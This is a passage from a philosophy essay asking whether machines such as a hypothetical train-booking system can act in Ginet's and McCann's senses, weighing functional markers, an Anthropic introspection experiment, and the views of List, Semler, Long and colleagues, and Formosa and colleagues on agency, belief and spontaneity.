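Ginet could avoid the conclusion by saying that the actish quality marks action only in persons, and that machines might act because of some other feature. Bayne, who thinks volitions are always conscious, describes a similar possibility when he explains the view he opposes. Even if volitions could be either conscious or unconscious, he writes, some kinds of mind might be capable only of conscious ones and others only of unconscious ones.

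This would let Ginet avoid the question of machines, but it would weaken his account of people. He introduced the actish quality to explain what distinguishes acts from things that merely happen. If the booking is also an act, it must share something other than a feeling with the man's silently saying "Shucks!" Ginet would then need to explain why this shared feature isn't what makes the man's utterance an act.

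"Action" might name one thing in people and another in machines, with no feature common to both, just as "jade" names two different minerals. The system would then still not be doing what people do when they act, as the original argument concluded.

It is also unclear why Ginet's criterion should apply only to persons. A bear that takes food from a campsite may well feel that it is making its movements happen, and Ginet would have no good reason to deny that it acts. His criterion most naturally covers all beings with the right kind of experience, and so again excludes the booking system.

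### A marker that nobody feels

A smaller change would keep an inner mark of action but not require anyone to feel it. The mark would be whatever state does the job that the actish quality seems to do in people. It would accompany what a system does, be absent from what merely happens in it, and let the system tell the two apart. Philosophers call this kind of definition *functional* because it identifies a state by the job it does.

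An experiment reported by the AI company Anthropic in 2025 gives some idea of what such a marker could be. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces text a piece at a time, and at each step it takes in the conversation so far, including its own part. Researchers can therefore insert a word into the model's part that the model did not produce. Anthropic's researchers inserted out-of-place words, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say them. It typically answered that the word was an accident. In other trials, the researchers also inserted the model's internal pattern for the word into its processing, starting before the word appeared. The model then tended to accept the word as intended, and it could offer a reason for having chosen it.

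The conversation was the same with and without the planted pattern, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its own earlier internal state, not only on whether the word fitted. Such a state is a plausible candidate for a functional marker of one's own doings.

The result is not evidence that the model felt anything. The researchers observed what it wrote and how this varied with its internal processing, and both could have been the same whether or not the model had experiences. A person's report that she meant to say a word tells us something about her experience only because we already have good reason to think that people have experiences and describe them in such reports.

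The planted pattern is awkward even as a marker of action, because the model accepted a word that the researchers had inserted. If the marker were enough to make something an act, the researchers would have turned their own insertion into something the model did. This is stranger than Ginet's claim about the surgeon who stimulates a woman's brain, because the surgeon at least produces a willing in her, while the model did not produce the word at all.

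A defender of the functional marker could reply that it is only a fallible sign of action. But then something else must make a word the model's own act. The obvious candidate is that an earlier state of the model caused the word in the right way, which is a causal theory of action.

A more basic reason why Ginet could not accept a functional marker is that such a marker is not intrinsic to the event it marks. A state's function consists in its causes and effects, so the same pattern might have a different function, or none, in a differently organised system. Anyone who adopts a functional marker therefore gives up the claim that Ginet and McCann share. The resulting account would be closer to Lawrence Davis's idea of volition than to Ginet's.

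One might try to detect the feeling itself instead of looking for a substitute. In *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Das (2023) suggests that functional tests can monitor one side of a conscious machine's agency. For the felt side, including a sense of "mineness" in creative thinking, Das proposes using integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. If this worked, one could look for something like the actish quality in a machine.

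But the proposal assumes that a conscious machine's experience would resemble that of a human problem solver. Das's own comparison gives some reason to doubt this. People need creativity because they can't search through every possible combination of ideas, and Das locates the sense of mineness in forging a new path after getting stuck. The chess computer Deep Blue had 480 chips that could each search at least two million positions a second. A machine that can search on this scale may not get stuck in the same way, and then it wouldn't need the process in which Das locates the feeling.

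### Agency described from outside

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List defines free will by three conditions, none of which requires an inner mark. The system must act towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires, it must have different courses of action open to it, and its beliefs, desires or intentions must make the difference to what it does. On his account, others can establish that a system has free will by explaining its behaviour, without knowing whether it has experiences.

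List adapts this approach from Daniel Dennett, who sometimes held that anything we can usefully predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it is an agent by definition. List instead treats the usefulness of such explanations as evidence that a system really is an agent, much as the success of explanations that appeal to gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

List also excludes simple devices, because he attributes free will only where treating a system as making choices clearly explains more than a mechanical description does. One can describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be warmer, but a mechanical description explains its behaviour just as well. The same is true of a simple chess program, which one can describe as a rule that takes each board position to the next.

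The booking system may well qualify. A list of its calculations would explain how it came to buy this particular ticket, but would not make it obvious that the system would have bought any ticket that got the traveller to Leeds by noon. List's condition of control requires that the system would not have booked the 9.35 without the goal of getting her there by noon, and that with this goal it would still have booked the 9.35 in slightly different circumstances.

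List holds that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will, so a zombie could have free will and a passive machine that only had experiences would not. He and Ginet can agree about all of the zombie's behaviour and internal processes and still disagree about whether it acts. If we want a concept of action for explaining and predicting behaviour, List's is more useful, because adding or removing experience would not change the explanation.

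Ginet wanted to explain something else, the difference between thinking of a number and having it come to mind. List can try to explain this by saying that the person's goals account for the first but not the second. This works less well for things people do for no reason, such as Ginet's crossing his legs. List could say that someone with the general capacity for choice sometimes does things that her goals don't explain. But he would still have to say what makes crossing one's legs for no reason something one does, when an unnoticed twitch of the same leg just happens.

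List's definition requires a person's mental states to make a causal difference to her free actions, so adopting it would mean abandoning Ginet's and McCann's theories rather than extending them to machines.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues more directly that action does not require experience. Semler imagines a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs except consciousness. To act intentionally, it would need beliefs, desires and intentions, and Semler gives everyday examples of each that seem to involve no feeling. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport to Zurich. Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard. Ambre intends to raise her arm, and although her arm may feel heavy, there is nothing it is like to intend to raise it.

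Ginet could accept all three examples. He attributes the actish quality to volitions, not to beliefs, desires or intentions. Semler's argument starts from the causal theory of action, which Ginet rejects, so he need not accept its conclusion that the robot acts. Semler also mentions that drivers are unaware of each press of the brake, but Ginet could treat these presses like any other absent-minded action.

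### Whether belief and desire need experience

Semler's examples also leave open whether something that never feels anything can have beliefs. Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious, so the examples show only that a conscious person can have a belief without feeling anything.

Long and colleagues describe two views of what it takes to have beliefs and desires. On one, a system has them if its states play the right roles, which are roughly to represent how things are and how they ought to be. On the other, it must also feel like something for the system to represent things in these ways. Someone who holds the second view would say that the booking system registers that the 9.05 is full and tends to book trains that arrive by noon, but has no beliefs or desires.

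Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country is a possible counterexample to this view, since she has it even when she isn't consciously thinking about Switzerland. Defenders of the view could answer that her belief is about Switzerland because of its connection with conscious thoughts she has had or could have. A system that never has experiences has no conscious thoughts to give its states their content.

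If this view is right, the causal theory also excludes machines without experience, because it requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Such machines would also fail List's condition that an agent act on beliefs and desires. List acknowledges that some philosophers think agency requires consciousness, but he prefers "thin" definitions that build in as few assumptions as possible. That preference is sensible for someone who wants a test that people can apply, but it doesn't show that the other philosophers are wrong.

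Research on language models has so far addressed only whether they have states that function as beliefs. List cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), who found that models had learned consistent representations of where places are and when things happened, including individual units that encoded positions in space or time. This counts against critics' claim that the models are "stochastic parrots", which reproduce statistical patterns in text without representing anything, but it can't establish whether the models' representations involve any experience.

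Bayne argues that only conscious states can contribute to a person's central coordination, which might be another reason to exclude machines. His evidence is about human perception, however, so the argument may not hold for a system organised differently. The booking system has to combine the timetable with the traveller's deadline, detect that the 9.05 is full, and change the booking if she writes that her meeting has moved, which looks at least something like central coordination.

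If global workspace theory is true, a system is conscious when it makes information available throughout itself in the right way. The booking system would then be conscious if it coordinated its activities this way, and Bayne's premise would not exclude it. If experience is something more than such availability, Semler is right that a zombie could have the availability without the experience, and Bayne's evidence gives no reason to think that the booking system would need experience to coordinate what it does.

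Bayne could reply that central coordination means rational contact with judgements, desires and intentions, and that a system without experience has none of these. But that reply would rely on the view that such states require experience, and his premise about coordination would add little to that view.

### Agency in a thinner sense

Ginet could also accept that a system without experience performs no actions but still has agency in some lesser sense. Philosophers already use "agency" this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beings incapable of intentional action seem able to show genuine agency.

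Long and colleagues describe several levels. In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and responds to them, which includes a thermostat. A slightly narrower sense covers things that learn and pursue goals, such as a simple program that learns to play noughts and crosses. Above these they place three levels of "robust agency":

- *Intentional agency* is the capacity to set and pursue goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions. The booking system would have it if its representations of the timetable, the deadline and the plan were states of these kinds.
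- *Reflective agency* adds the capacity to endorse or reject one's own beliefs, desires and intentions. The system might find that it keeps choosing the cheapest seats and come to want not to.
- *Rational agency* adds the capacity to judge whether one's attitudes and actions are justified, and to adopt principles. The system might adopt a rule against cancelling anything without asking.

Long and colleagues leave open whether any of these levels requires consciousness. If none does, a system could reach the highest level and still perform no actions in Ginet's sense. Conversely, a mouse that felt its movements as its own would act in Ginet's sense even if it could not reflect on its desires. The levels rank agents by how sophisticated their thinking is, while Ginet's criterion depends on a feeling that a very simple creature could have.

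The thinner sense may matter more for some purposes. On one theory of welfare, a being's life goes better when its desires are satisfied, whether or not it feels anything. Long and colleagues take seriously the possibility that some AI systems matter morally for this reason. If so, learning that a system did not act in Ginet's sense would not settle how people should treat it.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI systems have even the thinner kind of agency, though they don't think such agency requires consciousness. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, they count a bacterium as an agent because it continually adjusts to its surroundings in order to survive. They think current AI systems aren't agents because these systems pursue objectives that their designers set and can't adapt as a bacterium does.

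The complaint about adaptation was already doubtful when it was made. Long and colleagues describe a DeepMind agent that quickly learned unfamiliar tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. They also describe Cicero, a Meta program that played the strategy game Diplomacy and changed its plans as it negotiated with other players.

An AI system did not choose its objective, but neither did a bacterium choose to pursue survival, and people do not choose to feel hungry. Formosa and colleagues might answer that survival is the bacterium's own goal because the bacterium ceases to exist if it fails, whereas nothing happens to the booking system if the traveller misses her meeting. This difference is real, but it is not clear that it matters for agency, since people also do things that make no difference to their survival, such as booking seats for strangers.

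### Spontaneity and machines

McCann's requirement that willing and deciding be spontaneous could exclude a machine whether or not it had experience. Suppose that the booking system does have experiences and seems to itself to settle on the 9.35, but that its program, its stored data and the traveller's request together made this choice inevitable. Ginet would say that the system acted, though not freely. McCann suggested in 1997 that something in the nature of willing prevents anything from causing it. If that is right, the system neither willed nor decided anything.

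McCann (1998) defends the libertarian view that people both form and carry out intentions with a freedom that determinism would rule out. So the difficulty would arise both when the system settled on the 9.35 and when it bought the ticket.

Adding chance to the system would not make its choices uncaused. Language models often use random numbers to select among likely continuations of a text. These numbers usually come from another calculation, but an engineer could take them from a radioactive source instead. It might then be undetermined whether the system books the 9.35 or the 9.40, but the decay of an atom would still help to cause the choice.

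An undetermined choice can still have a cause. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilist theories, people once thought that all causes necessitate their effects, so anyone who held that free actions are undetermined had to hold that they are uncaused. The idea that a cause can merely make its effect probable became popular only in the twentieth century. The radioactive source would be such a cause, so it could make the system's choice undetermined without making it uncaused.

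List offers another way to find openness in a deterministic machine. We can describe the booking system in terms of its circuits or in terms of its goals and options. Many states of the circuits correspond to the same goals and options, and some may lead it to choose the 9.35 and others the 9.40. Someone who knows only the system's goals and options therefore can't tell which it will choose, even in principle, although the exact state of the circuits determines the choice. List thinks the alternatives that matter for free will are those at the level of goals and options.

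This may satisfy a *compatibilist*, who thinks people can be free even if determinism is true. But it does not meet McCann's requirement, because the circuits still cause the choice, however we describe it.

Another common doubt about machines is that they do nothing until asked. List replies that a system may exercise agency only at certain times, as a hibernating animal does, and that some systems could work unprompted for long periods. He imagines a drone that watches a coastline and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. McCann, however, requires spontaneity, which is different from initiative. A woman who accepts a job is responding to an offer, but she still accepts it spontaneously in McCann's sense. The system's waiting for the traveller's request is therefore no evidence that it lacks spontaneity.

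Similar reasoning about causes could be a problem for human beings. List quotes Dennett's description of a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a "mindless mechanism". If the activity of these cells causes what we call people's decisions, and nothing can cause a decision, then people never decide anything. McCann would instead argue that since people plainly do decide, nothing causes their decisions.

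This argument would be harder to make about the booking system, since engineers could in principle trace each of its choices to the calculations that produced it. But someone who knew enough about the brain might be able to trace a person's decision in much the same way. To treat the two differently, McCann would again have to say what a human decision contains besides brain activity.

This does not rule out spontaneous machines altogether. God, as McCann conceives of him, could presumably create a machine's decisions as directly as a person's. A programmer could not, because she can affect what happens only by causing it, like the neuroscientist with her electrode.
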